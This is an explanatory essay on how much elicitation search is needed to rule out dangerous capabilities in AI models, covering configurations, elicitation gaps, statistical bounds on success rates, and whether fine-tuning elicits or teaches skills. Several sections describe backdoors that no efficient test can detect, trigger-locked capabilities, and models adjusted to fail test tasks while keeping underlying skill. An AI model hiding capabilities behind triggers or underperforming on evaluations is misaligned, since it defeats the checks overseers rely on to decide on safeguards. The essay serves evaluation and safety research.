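# How much elicitation search is enough to rule out a dangerous capability in an AI model

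## What does it mean to search for a capability and to certify that it is absent?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm if someone misused it, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent laboratories run them too. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, write prose and computer code, and can carry out long tasks when connected to other software. Their abilities come from training rather than being programmed by hand, so developers have to find out afterwards what a model can do.

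Before a company sells access to a new model, it needs to know whether the model can break into a poorly defended network from start to finish. If it can, a customer with no training in computer security can use it to do so, and the company needs filters, account monitoring or a smaller circle of customers. If it can't, the company can avoid much of that expense. Because the choice of safeguards depends on this negative answer, developers have built it into the safety frameworks that set out their testing rules. Under one framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer moves a model on to in-depth testing whenever preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities".

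A model's performance depends heavily on how the tester sets it up. A model may fail a task when asked a bare question, but complete the same task when given a command line and several tries. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a July 2025 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports research indicating that such improvements after training can match the effect of five to twenty times more training compute. A tester who sees a failure therefore has to ask whether the model cannot do the task or the set-up was poor.

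### Capability, elicitation and configuration

A capability is what people can get a model to do within a stated budget, whether or not the model does it by default. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, gave three reasons to look beyond default behaviour in its guidelines for evaluators. Someone may modify the model, for instance after stealing it. Users of a widely available model will try many clever prompts and tools. And an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while it keeps most of the underlying skill.

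Elicitation is any procedure for bringing out a model's best performance on a task. The easiest form is rewording the prompt, the text that the model receives. Another form is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen data. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Fine-tuning requires hyperparameters, settings that the engineer fixes before training starts, such as the number of training steps or the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). A third form leaves the weights unchanged and adds a scaffold (often called a harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how a model may finish a long task with a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions, even if it never completes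 that task with a simpler harness.

A configuration is one complete choice of prompt, tools, training data, hyperparameters, running time, and sampling settings, which govern how randomly the model picks its next word. Each score measures the model under one configuration. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it states how the testers elicited the capability.

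The search budget is the compute, data, attempts, skill and time that a person may use to try configurations. Skill is included because two people with the same money will not reach the same configurations. UK AISI distinguishes malicious actors by their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their subject knowledge for writing good prompts and judging the answers, and their access to computing power.

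### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A little notation makes the problem easier to state. Let S(M, c) be the score of model M in configuration c, for instance the share of a set of network-attack tasks that it completes. An adversary with budget B can reach some configurations and not others. Let C be the highest score among those within reach:

C = max S(M, c), over all configurations c that an adversary can reach within budget B

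Increasing the budget B can raise C but never lower it, because an adversary with a larger budget can still do everything a smaller one allows. C also depends on who holds the weights. If only the developer does, an outsider may be unable to fine-tune the model, in which case the maximum excludes configurations that involve fine-tuning.

An evaluator cannot try every configuration. She tries some number n of them, all within the same budget, and reports the best result:

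max { S(M, c₁), …, S(M, cₙ) } ≤ C

The inequality holds because the maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. The best score found is therefore a lower bound on C, meaning the model can do at least this well. The difference between the two sides is the elicitation gap, whose size the evaluator does not know because she does not know C.

Let T be the danger threshold, the score at which the developer or regulator would treat the model as dangerous. One configuration within budget that scores T or more is enough to show that the capability is present. To certify that it is absent, the evaluator must show that C is below T, which requires an upper bound on C, but a search gives only lower bounds. Even if every configuration tried scores below T, the inequality above allows C to be on either side of the threshold.

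Some definitions of a capability evaluation skip the step from the best score found to an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score a model will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer chooses the risk measure, builds a proxy task that resembles the harmful one, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates to the real risk. This definition describes what a developer wants from an evaluation, but elicitation itself yields only the best score found. Treating that score as an upper bound requires a further argument that no reachable configuration does much better. Most of the essay consists of such arguments and the ways they can fail. OpenAI makes the same distinction when it asks evaluators to describe a score as a lower-bound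 estimate if performance was still improving at the largest budget they could manage.

A developer can partly make up for a weaker search by setting a lower threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) to show that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. It treats a sufficiently conservative threshold as a partial remedy for imperfect elicitation. If real harm would begin at 50% on the proxy tasks and the developer sets T at 20%, a model can be somewhat more capable than its tests indicated without being dangerous. But the margin has to exceed the elicitation gap, so the developer still needs some idea of how large that gap might be.

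### Three claims about a capability that nobody found

After a failed search, an evaluator might say "we did not find it", meaning that the best score among configurations c₁ to cₙ was below T. This statement is about the evaluator's own work, and honest records are enough to establish it. Its value to anyone else depends on which configurations the evaluator tried.

"An adversary with budget B would not find it" is a much larger claim, and a decision to release a model usually rests on it. Showing that C is below T would establish the claim outright. That standard is strict because it assumes the adversary finds the best configuration he could possibly reach, while a real adversary also has to search for it and may miss it. Redwood Research describes a more practical approach, in which a developer hires a red team to attack its own system and compares the team's labour and skill with those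 of the adversaries it is worried about. In its example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists probably will too.

The comparison works for a named adversary at a given time. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could find a substitute for the whole machine-learning research community, which keeps publishing better scaffolds and training methods after the test. C can therefore rise even if the weights don't change. A developer can repeat the test as methods improve. If the result changes, it can withdraw a model whose weights it has kept on its own secure servers, but not one whose weights it has published.

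The broadest claim is "no procedure could find it", which means that C stays below T however large B becomes. This is nearly always false for a model that people can keep training. Redwood Research says that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the year 2024 appears in its prompt, if someone trained it directly to do so. With enough data and compute, fine-tuning can teach the model something new, and at the extreme an adversary could overwrite the weights and train a different model. The claim therefore needs a limit on B, since otherwise it is about whether anyone could build a model with the capability, not whether this model has it.

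### An invented example

In this invented example, an evaluator has 100 network-attack tasks and a threshold T of 50%. She tests one model in three configurations, and for simplicity her scores have no measurement error.

| Configuration | What an adversary would need | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no tools | An ordinary account | 5% |
| Scaffold with a command line, memory and ten attempts | An ordinary account, a good programmer, $2,000 | 30% |
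| The same scaffold, after fine-tuning on worked solutions | The model's weights, a small team, $50,000 | 60% |

If she had stopped after the plain question, she could have said only that the model completes 5% of the tasks when someone simply asks, and that C is at least 5%. This would not have shown that the model is bad at network attacks, since the same weights complete 30% of the tasks with better software around them. The 30% result raises the lower bound on C but is still under the threshold. A report written at this point would record a failed search, but neither result rules out a C of 45% or 80%.

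The 60% result shows that the capability is present for a group that has stolen the weights and has $50,000 to spend, because C for that group is at least 60%, which is over the threshold. Further failed attempts to elicit the capability would not change this. Measured against this group's budget, the elicitation gap in the earlier report was at least 30 points.

A lone customer with an ordinary account and $5,000 cannot use the fine-tuned configuration, so his C is a different number. The evaluator knows that it is at least 30%, but not whether it is below 50%, because a $4,000 scaffold she has not tried might score 55%. The fine-tuned score of 60% is still evidence about what he could achieve, although it gives no formal bound. Most of the skill may already have been in the weights before fine-tuning brought it out, in which case a better prompt could perhaps do the same. Or the worked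 solutions may have taught the model something it did not know. These two explanations call for different decisions about the customer, and the evaluator cannot tell which is right from the three scores alone.

### How UK AISI runs an elicitation experiment

UK AISI's Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising how the institute runs elicitation experiments, and published the result as a checklist. Researchers first measure the model's score in a simple configuration, as a baseline for telling whether later changes help. They choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They then fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might raise the score, such as having the model write out its reasoning before it answers. They record failed attempts as well as successful ones. UK AISI says this saves colleagues from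 repeating the failures, but outsiders also need the record to judge how wide a search was.

The checklist also guards against data leakage, in which information about the test tasks gets into the tuning. The risk comes from picking the best of many prompts. Suppose an evaluator writes twenty prompts, each with a true success rate of 30%, and scores each one on twenty tasks. If the results vary independently, at least one prompt will reach 50% by luck in about 63% of such experiments. The evaluator would then report a dangerous capability that the model doesn't have. Tuning on too few tasks can also make the evaluator underestimate the model, if the chosen prompt suits those tasks but does worse than a plainer one on others.

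The remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and report the score on another. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, refers evaluators to UK AISI's protocol and suggests a three-way split. Evaluators use two to five tasks to explore by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. No task appears in more than one set, and evaluators do not look at the last set until tuning is over. The 100 tasks in the invented example might be split into 3, 75 and 22. Reporting on fewer tasks makes the score less precise. If the true score is 30%, a measurement on 22 tasks has a standard error of about ten percentage points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters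 more.

METR proposed a separate policy for failures on the reserved test tasks. Some failures are spurious, such as when the software cuts off the instructions, or when the model refuses on ethical grounds and a little fine-tuning would remove the refusal. An adversary would get past these easily, so the evaluator fixes them and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical idea, have no obvious fix. Evaluators try to fix these on the development tasks, and count them as real failures if they recur in the final test. METR also treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks as a sign of overfitting. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", because it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method.

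The evaluator must still decide when to stop. Under METR's procedure, she may stop once she has dealt with the spurious failures and the five most important causes of failure, even if new kinds keep appearing. She then declares that she knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally a second team tries to prove her wrong. *Safety case template for frontier AI* sets a stricter standard for the most capable adversaries: ideally, the search continues until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. Both rules cover only methods known at the time, whereas C is the maximum over every configuration within budget, including those nobody has thought of yet.

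## Why can a failed search not prove a capability absent?

A failed search leaves open whether C, the best score within an adversary's reach, is below the danger threshold T. The argument has three steps:

1. C is below T only if every configuration within the budget scores below T.
2. An evaluator tries only some of those configurations.
3. The scores she has seen imply nothing about the configurations she has not tried, unless she assumes something that links the two.

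A failed search can therefore establish absence only with the help of a linking assumption, and that assumption needs evidence of its own.

Even if the evaluator narrowed her claim from every configuration to the few that a particular adversary would try, she would still be making a claim about configurations that she has not run, because she does not know which ones he would try.

A tester could in principle try every elicitation method, because any real budget allows only finitely many. This is practical for a tiny system, such as a program with twenty yes-or-no inputs, which has about a million possible input combinations. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but no tester could try a noticeable share of the rest. The count also leaves out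 choices of tools, training data and hyperparameters.

A failed search is evidence about untried configurations only if something links them to the ones tried. Suppose two models behave identically in everything an evaluator tried, but one cannot complete the attack tasks at all, while the other completes them whenever the prompt contains a password she never typed. Her records are the same for both, so they cannot prove that either model lacks the capability. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a commercial example. A bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans, then checks the model on a fresh sample of applications. The check gives a good estimate of average accuracy, but it will miss strange behaviour on applications so rare that the sample contains none.

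### What could link the tried configurations to the untried ones?

One candidate is similarity. If similar configurations get similar scores, the evaluator learns about a whole neighbourhood from each trial. Suppose she knows that the score changes by at most L percentage points per unit of distance d between two configurations:

S(M, c′) ≤ S(M, c) + L × d(c, c′)

If her best score is 30% and T is 50%, then no configuration closer than 20/L to one she tried can reach the threshold. This would prove the capability absent in the region she covered. But if a configuration has ten settings and she needs five values of each, she has to run 5¹⁰ configurations, or almost ten million, to cover the region.

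She also has to know L, and there is little reason to think it is small for language models. *Limitations*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, cites 2023 research in which performance varied by up to 76 percent with seemingly trivial changes to the format of the worked examples in a prompt. Relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1) or adding a space can change accuracy by about five percentage points. Large changes also have no obvious measure of distance. GPT-4 seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers wrote suitable software around it, and it is hard to say how "near" that software was to a plain question.

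Engineers can sometimes make a model behave similarly on similar inputs instead of assuming that it does. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages a classifier's output over small random changes to the input. The averaged classifier gives almost the same output for any two inputs closer than a chosen distance, even if someone built the original classifier maliciously, but the method guarantees nothing about inputs farther apart. Choosing a larger distance reduces accuracy more, and showing that the averaged classifier is still accurate requires smoothness conditions on the true answers and the inputs.

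A failed search is still some evidence that a capability is absent. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have a capability or lack it, and her search would miss it 40% of the time if it were there. After a failed search, she should put the chance that the model has it at about 29%. The argument above is only that she cannot reach zero. To calculate the 29%, she also needs an estimate of how often her search misses, which the failed search cannot supply.

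The third objection is that engineers routinely accept untested cases. Aircraft makers bend a wing to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, but they don't then test every lighter load, because it follows from mechanics that a wing able to carry the heavy load will carry a lighter one of the same kind. That inference doesn't cover repeated loads. Many light loads can crack a wing that survived a single heavy one, so engineers test for metal fatigue separately.

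The closest an AI evaluator can come to testing a wing under excess load is to search with advantages that later users won't have, such as a version of the model without refusal training, or permission to fine-tune. If she fails to elicit the capability with these advantages, users without them will probably fail too. But no law of mechanics supports this inference, and users may have years to search, while she had weeks.

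### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

For some models, even a much cleverer search would not help. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour on certain inputs, called triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that someone who controls training can plant a backdoor in a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that no efficient test reveals. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

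Their more general theorem concerns an evaluator who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), then for every training procedure there is a way to produce backdoored classifiers that the evaluator cannot tell from honestly trained ones. Someone with a secret key can change a backdoored classifier's output by slightly altering any input. The evaluator cannot find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ, and seeing examples of altered inputs does not help her make new ones.

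In the other theorem, the evaluator has access to everything, including the weights and the training data, and still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. The theorem assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points, called lattice problems, are hard to solve. It covers one training method, Random Fourier Features, which produces a network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether the result extends to other popular training methods. Nobody has proved the assumption behind either theorem, although much cryptography depends on them.

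Extra training can fail to disturb a backdoor. The same paper proves that every network has an equivalent of similar size whose weights do not change under gradient descent, the standard training method, whatever the training goal. An evaluator who fine-tuned such a network would at least notice that the training had no effect.

The theorems are about classifiers, but an evaluator would face the same problem with a language model that performed a dangerous task only for someone with a key. An adversary without the key could not find the capability either, but it would still be present. The danger would come from whoever holds the key, perhaps an employee of the developer or someone who tampered with the training.

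Detection becomes easier when the defender already has a suspicious input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker chooses a normal function, and a trigger input is then drawn at random. The attacker builds a second function that disagrees with the normal one on the trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

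A defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time if the altered share of inputs is small enough. The richer the family of functions, the smaller that share must be. When computing power is limited, the defender can still win for any family that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the family of all polynomial-size circuits, which can compute anything a neural network of comparable size can.

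It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this sometimes works, depending on properties of the true answers and not on the model. According to Christiano and colleagues, the guarantees cover mathematically simple cases such as almost linear functions, which are much simpler than a language model.

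A developer may object that this argument doesn't apply to their model, because nobody planted anything in it and ordinary training does not lock capabilities behind a cryptographic key. There is good support for this objection. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves note that anyone can potentially exploit the weaknesses that arise naturally in training, whereas exploiting a planted one requires a key.

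*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples installs the condition that triggers the backdoor, the training procedure has learned that condition from them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover it. An attacker therefore cannot install a condition that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success at installing the condition and the defender's success at recovering it rose together when the condition was easy to learn. Both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

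Ordinary training also works by learning from examples, so it is unlikely to produce a cryptographic lock by accident. But Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which an evaluator looking for an unknown capability does not have. The proof also covers only reconstructing the whole trigger condition, and does not show that anyone can detect a backdoor or find a single trigger.

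A capability can also be hard to find without any cryptography. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out latent capabilities many times, sometimes long after a model's release. An evaluator who trusts the developer's account of the training can reasonably set aside the planted backdoor, but she still has to defend the quality of her search.

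### When fine-tuning teaches instead of revealing

An evaluator can also search too much. Fine-tuning can teach a model new capabilities as well as reveal existing ones, so an evaluator who trains without a budget limit will end up declaring almost every model dangerous.

Asking whether a model could ever have produced a behaviour before training does not settle whether the training elicited the behaviour or taught it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a language model gives some probability above zero to a great many sequences of tokens. A working attack program may be among them even if nobody would see it in a lifetime of sampling. Li and Liu therefore propose accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. In their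 terms, training elicits a capability when it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creates, or teaches, a capability when it brings new behaviours into the set.

A large jump in the score after training does not show whether the model gained a new capability or already had it. One common form of reinforcement learning rewards good responses and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Li and Liu show that the ideal result of such training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(R/β), up to a common scaling factor, where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a correct response starts out a million times rarer than the usual wrong one, it becomes the more common of the two once its reward advantage exceeds β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. When β is 0.1, that is an advantage of about 1.4. The score would then jump even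 though training had only reweighted responses the model could already give. The correct response was within an adversary's reach before training only if the adversary could have generated about a million samples and recognised the right one.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much the model had to take from the training data. Before each training example, they record the model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so a model that gives the correct answer a probability of one half has a loss of one bit. They add up these losses over the first pass through the n examples, and subtract what the finished model would lose on n fresh ones:

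EDL = (sum of losses before training on each example) − n × (final average loss on held-out examples)

Two hypothetical models answer four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and reach 0.2 bits on held-out questions after 1,000 training examples. One stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops to 0.2, so its excess description length (EDL) is 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The other improves steadily across all 1,000 examples, and its EDL is about 900 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model probably needed only a hint, while the second took in fifty times as much information.

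A hint can be enough to elicit a capability because a model may already be able to respond in several ways, with nothing in the prompt to indicate which one the tester wants. For example, it could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example may be enough to get the intended kind of answer. If the training labels are random, the expected EDL is zero however long training lasts, because memorising them does not help on new examples.

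*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to language models and finds that, in many cases of elicitation, a few bits from a single example unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap. Language models have billions of parameters, so such small changes are unlikely to contain the skill itself.

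The measure depends on the training procedure, so two values are comparable only if the evaluator used the same procedure for both. A model also learns the required answer format early, which can look like suddenly unlocking a capability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They describe their mathematical examples as illustrations that leave out much of how real networks learn.

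An evaluator can also run simpler checks on the invented model from the previous section, which completed 30% of the attack tasks with a scaffold and 60% after fine-tuning on worked solutions. She can cap the data and compute at what the adversary could obtain, so that the result stays relevant to that adversary even if some of the gain came from teaching. She can rule out memorised answers by scoring the model on held-out tasks that differ from the worked solutions. But she can't tell from a good held-out score whether fine-tuning elicited the skill or taught it, because people and models apply well-taught skills to new tasks.

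For that she needs a comparison model of similar general ability that lacks the skill, perhaps because its developer removed computer-security material from its training data. She can fine-tune it on the same worked solutions. If its score rises from 2% to 50%, the solutions teach much of what the tasks require. If it reaches only 6%, most of the skill was probably in the original model before fine-tuning. She has to know that the comparison model lacks the skill from how its developer built it, since a failed search could not show this. The models need similar general ability because a stronger one may learn faster from the same material.

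Prompts can also teach a model. *Limitations* describes how researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini, a language model, a grammar book and dictionary of Kalamang, a New Guinea language with about 100 speakers. Gemini then translated from Kalamang into English, although its training data almost certainly contained no Kalamang. Its weights did not change, and the knowledge came from the books. Under the definition used here, this translation counts as a capability if the adversary can obtain the books. For a dangerous task, the evaluator likewise has to decide which manuals to include in the budget, based on what the adversary can obtain.

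Donoway and colleagues explain that whether a capability is latent or absent matters for safety, because people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent one. Teaching a model a new capability requires more information, and the amount needed is easier to predict.

### When tests for the worst dangers are missing

Even with a sensible budget, an evaluator can find only the dangers she has tests for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build a mathematical model of this problem. They place dangers on a single scale of severity y, and give the tests a sensitivity r(y), the rate at which they detect danger at each level. The AI system has a true level yₜ, and tests for anything more severe always come back negative, so there are no false alarms. The evaluator reports ŷ, the highest level she detected. This estimate is a lower bound,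 and its distribution is

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

If r is a constant k, the reported level is on average about 1/k below the true level. If r is zero everywhere between a danger threshold and the true level, its integral over that range is zero, so the evaluator is certain to miss the crossing and her negative result carries no information.

One of their illustrations uses a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 5. If test sensitivity is modest but steady across the scale, the chance of never noticing that a system has passed the threshold is just under 10%. It rises to 40% if sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if the evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. It exceeds 80% if the threshold is also set above level 6.

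These figures fit a steady sensitivity of 0.5. At that sensitivity, by the same formula, evaluators underestimate a level 10 system by about 2 levels on average if testing is steady, and by about 4.6 levels if testing becomes sparser above level 6. The records of tests at lower levels could look equally thorough in both cases.

If evaluators move all the tests to the top of the scale, they have a good chance of eventually catching a very dangerous system, but they see little of the rise towards the threshold and have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe levels. They expect commercial competition to work against this division, since developers who want to release first have less time to build difficult tests.

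Bova and colleagues say the model's assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, because real tests produce false alarms and real evaluators combine several sets of tasks. They found it hard to infer sensitivity from published evaluations by either METR or Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Certification would also need an upper bound on what the system can do, and they leave the estimator for that bound to future work.

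## How many failed attempts are needed to bound a success rate?

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next with the same prompt and tools. If an evaluator runs the same task many times in one configuration and sees only failures, she can calculate how high the success rate might still be in that configuration, though not in others.

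### The arithmetic of zero successes

Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so that each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the probabilities multiply:

P(no success in n attempts) = (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 1%, a hundred attempts all fail about 37% of the time, so a hundred failures are poor evidence against a 1% success rate. To get a bound, the evaluator looks for the value of p at which an unbroken run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

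95% upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the rule for samples larger than 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a certain complication can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about one patient in 20.

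AdvBench, a widely used set of adversarial prompts for language models, has 520 entries. If a model gives no harmful output on any of them, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates. Solving the same equation for n gives the number of failures needed to exclude a given rate:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Ruling out a success rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence takes 299 independent attempts that all fail. For 0.1% it takes 2,995, and for 0.01% it takes 29,956. A rate ten times lower needs about ten times as many attempts, because seeing no successes is surprising only if the evaluator would have expected about three.

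The 95% confidence level means that if p were 0.57% or higher, 520 straight failures would happen at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that p is below 0.57%, which depends on how likely the evaluator thought each value of p was before she began. If she thought all values equally likely, her bound would again be 0.57%. With the Jeffreys prior, another conventional way to express ignorance, it would be about 0.37%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting bounds when every attempt fails, and recommends including real prior knowledge in the calculation.

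A bound on the success rate of a single attempt can also be falsely reassuring, because an adversary can usually try again. At a success rate of 0.57%, an adversary has a 44% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000. Keeping the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 10% requires a success rate per attempt under about 0.105%, which takes roughly 2,850 failures to show. Repetition helps most when the adversary can easily recognise a success. An attacker can see at once whether a program has broken into a network, but a novice may be unable to pick the one correct laboratory protocol out of a hundred wrong ones.

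### Deciding on a limit before the test

An evaluator who sees one or two successes may still be able to show that the success rate is acceptably low. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. According to its abstract, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the evaluator chooses a safety threshold p₀, counts k successes in n independent attempts, and tests whether the true rate is below p₀. She assumes that the rate is at or above p₀, and rejects this assumption only if so few successes would be unlikely were it true. With a 1% threshold and a 5% error rate, she can pass the model after no successes in 299 attempts, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628.

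She has to choose one of these plans beforehand. Suppose she runs 299 attempts, sees a success, attributes it to a glitch, and reports only a fresh run of 299. A model with a true rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, and the risk of false certification (declaring a capability absent when it is present) rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

Short tests also fail many acceptable models. A model with a true success rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the threshold, has about a 45% chance of producing at least one success in 299 attempts. A developer who expects a rate near 0.2% would therefore do better to plan more attempts and allow a few successes.

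Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every attempt and stops once it is strong enough. Their method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two specific rates, such as a dangerous rate of 1% and a safe rate of 0.1%. With these rates, each failure multiplies the odds in favour of "safe" by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides them by ten. If both error rates are set at 5%, the evaluator passes the model when the product of these factors reaches 19 and fails it when the product drops to 1/19. The model therefore passes if its first 326 attempts all fail, and fails if it succeeds twice within about the first 185. According to the abstract, sequential testing gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

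Testing many capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model sits exactly at the threshold for ten independent capabilities and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, that chance is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so for ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, the evaluator needs 528 straight failures on each instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction from Simes's method, which ranks the results and applies a graded standard, so it can be less strict when several results are strong.

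Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, advise leniency with such corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. Their advice fits studies that start by assuming the model gives no dangerous help and look for evidence that it does, where a stricter standard makes danger harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming danger, so a stricter standard makes it harder to conclude that the model is safe. An evaluator who copies a correction from one kind of study to the other can weaken the protection she meant to add.

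Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply their tests to published data and conclude that several widely cited evaluations that reported a capability was absent had too little statistical power to support the policy claims attached to them. The abstract does not name the evaluations.

### How far a null result should move an evaluator's belief

An upper bound tells the evaluator which success rates remain plausible, but it does not tell her how much less likely the model is to be dangerous. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, approaches this by comparing a dangerous model with an acceptable one. Let q₁ be the probability that one run of a test procedure elicits the harmful behaviour from a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable model. After n independent runs without a success,

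odds of danger after = odds of danger before × [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The factor in brackets, raised to the power n, is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evaluator has learned nothing from the result, and the closer it is to 0, the stronger the failures are as evidence of safety. In the earlier example of a search that would miss a capability 40% of the time, n is 1, q₁ is 60% and q₀ is zero, so the ratio is 0.4.

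The rates in the table are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. The last column shows an evaluator's final credence if she started at 50%.

| Procedure, all runs without success | Runs (n) | q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| Expert campaign that separates the two models well | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
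| Expert campaign that separates them poorly | 1 | 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |
| The same poor campaign, repeated | 5 | 90% | 85% | 0.13 | 12% |
| Expert campaign that does not separate them | 1 | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

One good campaign provides more evidence here than 520 prompts, and Kaur calculates that the benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match it. The last campaign provides no evidence because it breaks nine out of ten acceptable models as well as nine out of ten dangerous ones, so the chance of failure is one in ten for either kind. This can happen if the grader accepts any text that looks alarming, or if the procedure involves so much fine-tuning that it teaches the skill to almost every model. Red teams often report their attack success rate, which corresponds to q₁, but without q₀ readers cannot tell how much evidence a failed attack provides.

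How small the ratio has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur derives a limit τ from the loss ratio L, the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay:

τ = 1 / (L × odds of danger before the test)

Suppose a regulator starts at even odds that a model is dangerous and thinks a dangerous release is a hundred times worse than a delay. The regulator then needs testing to bring those odds down to 0.01 or less. If an acceptable model misbehaves half as often as a dangerous one, this takes 915 prompts with no misbehavior when the dangerous rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. If a benchmark is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds once the dangerous rate falls below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

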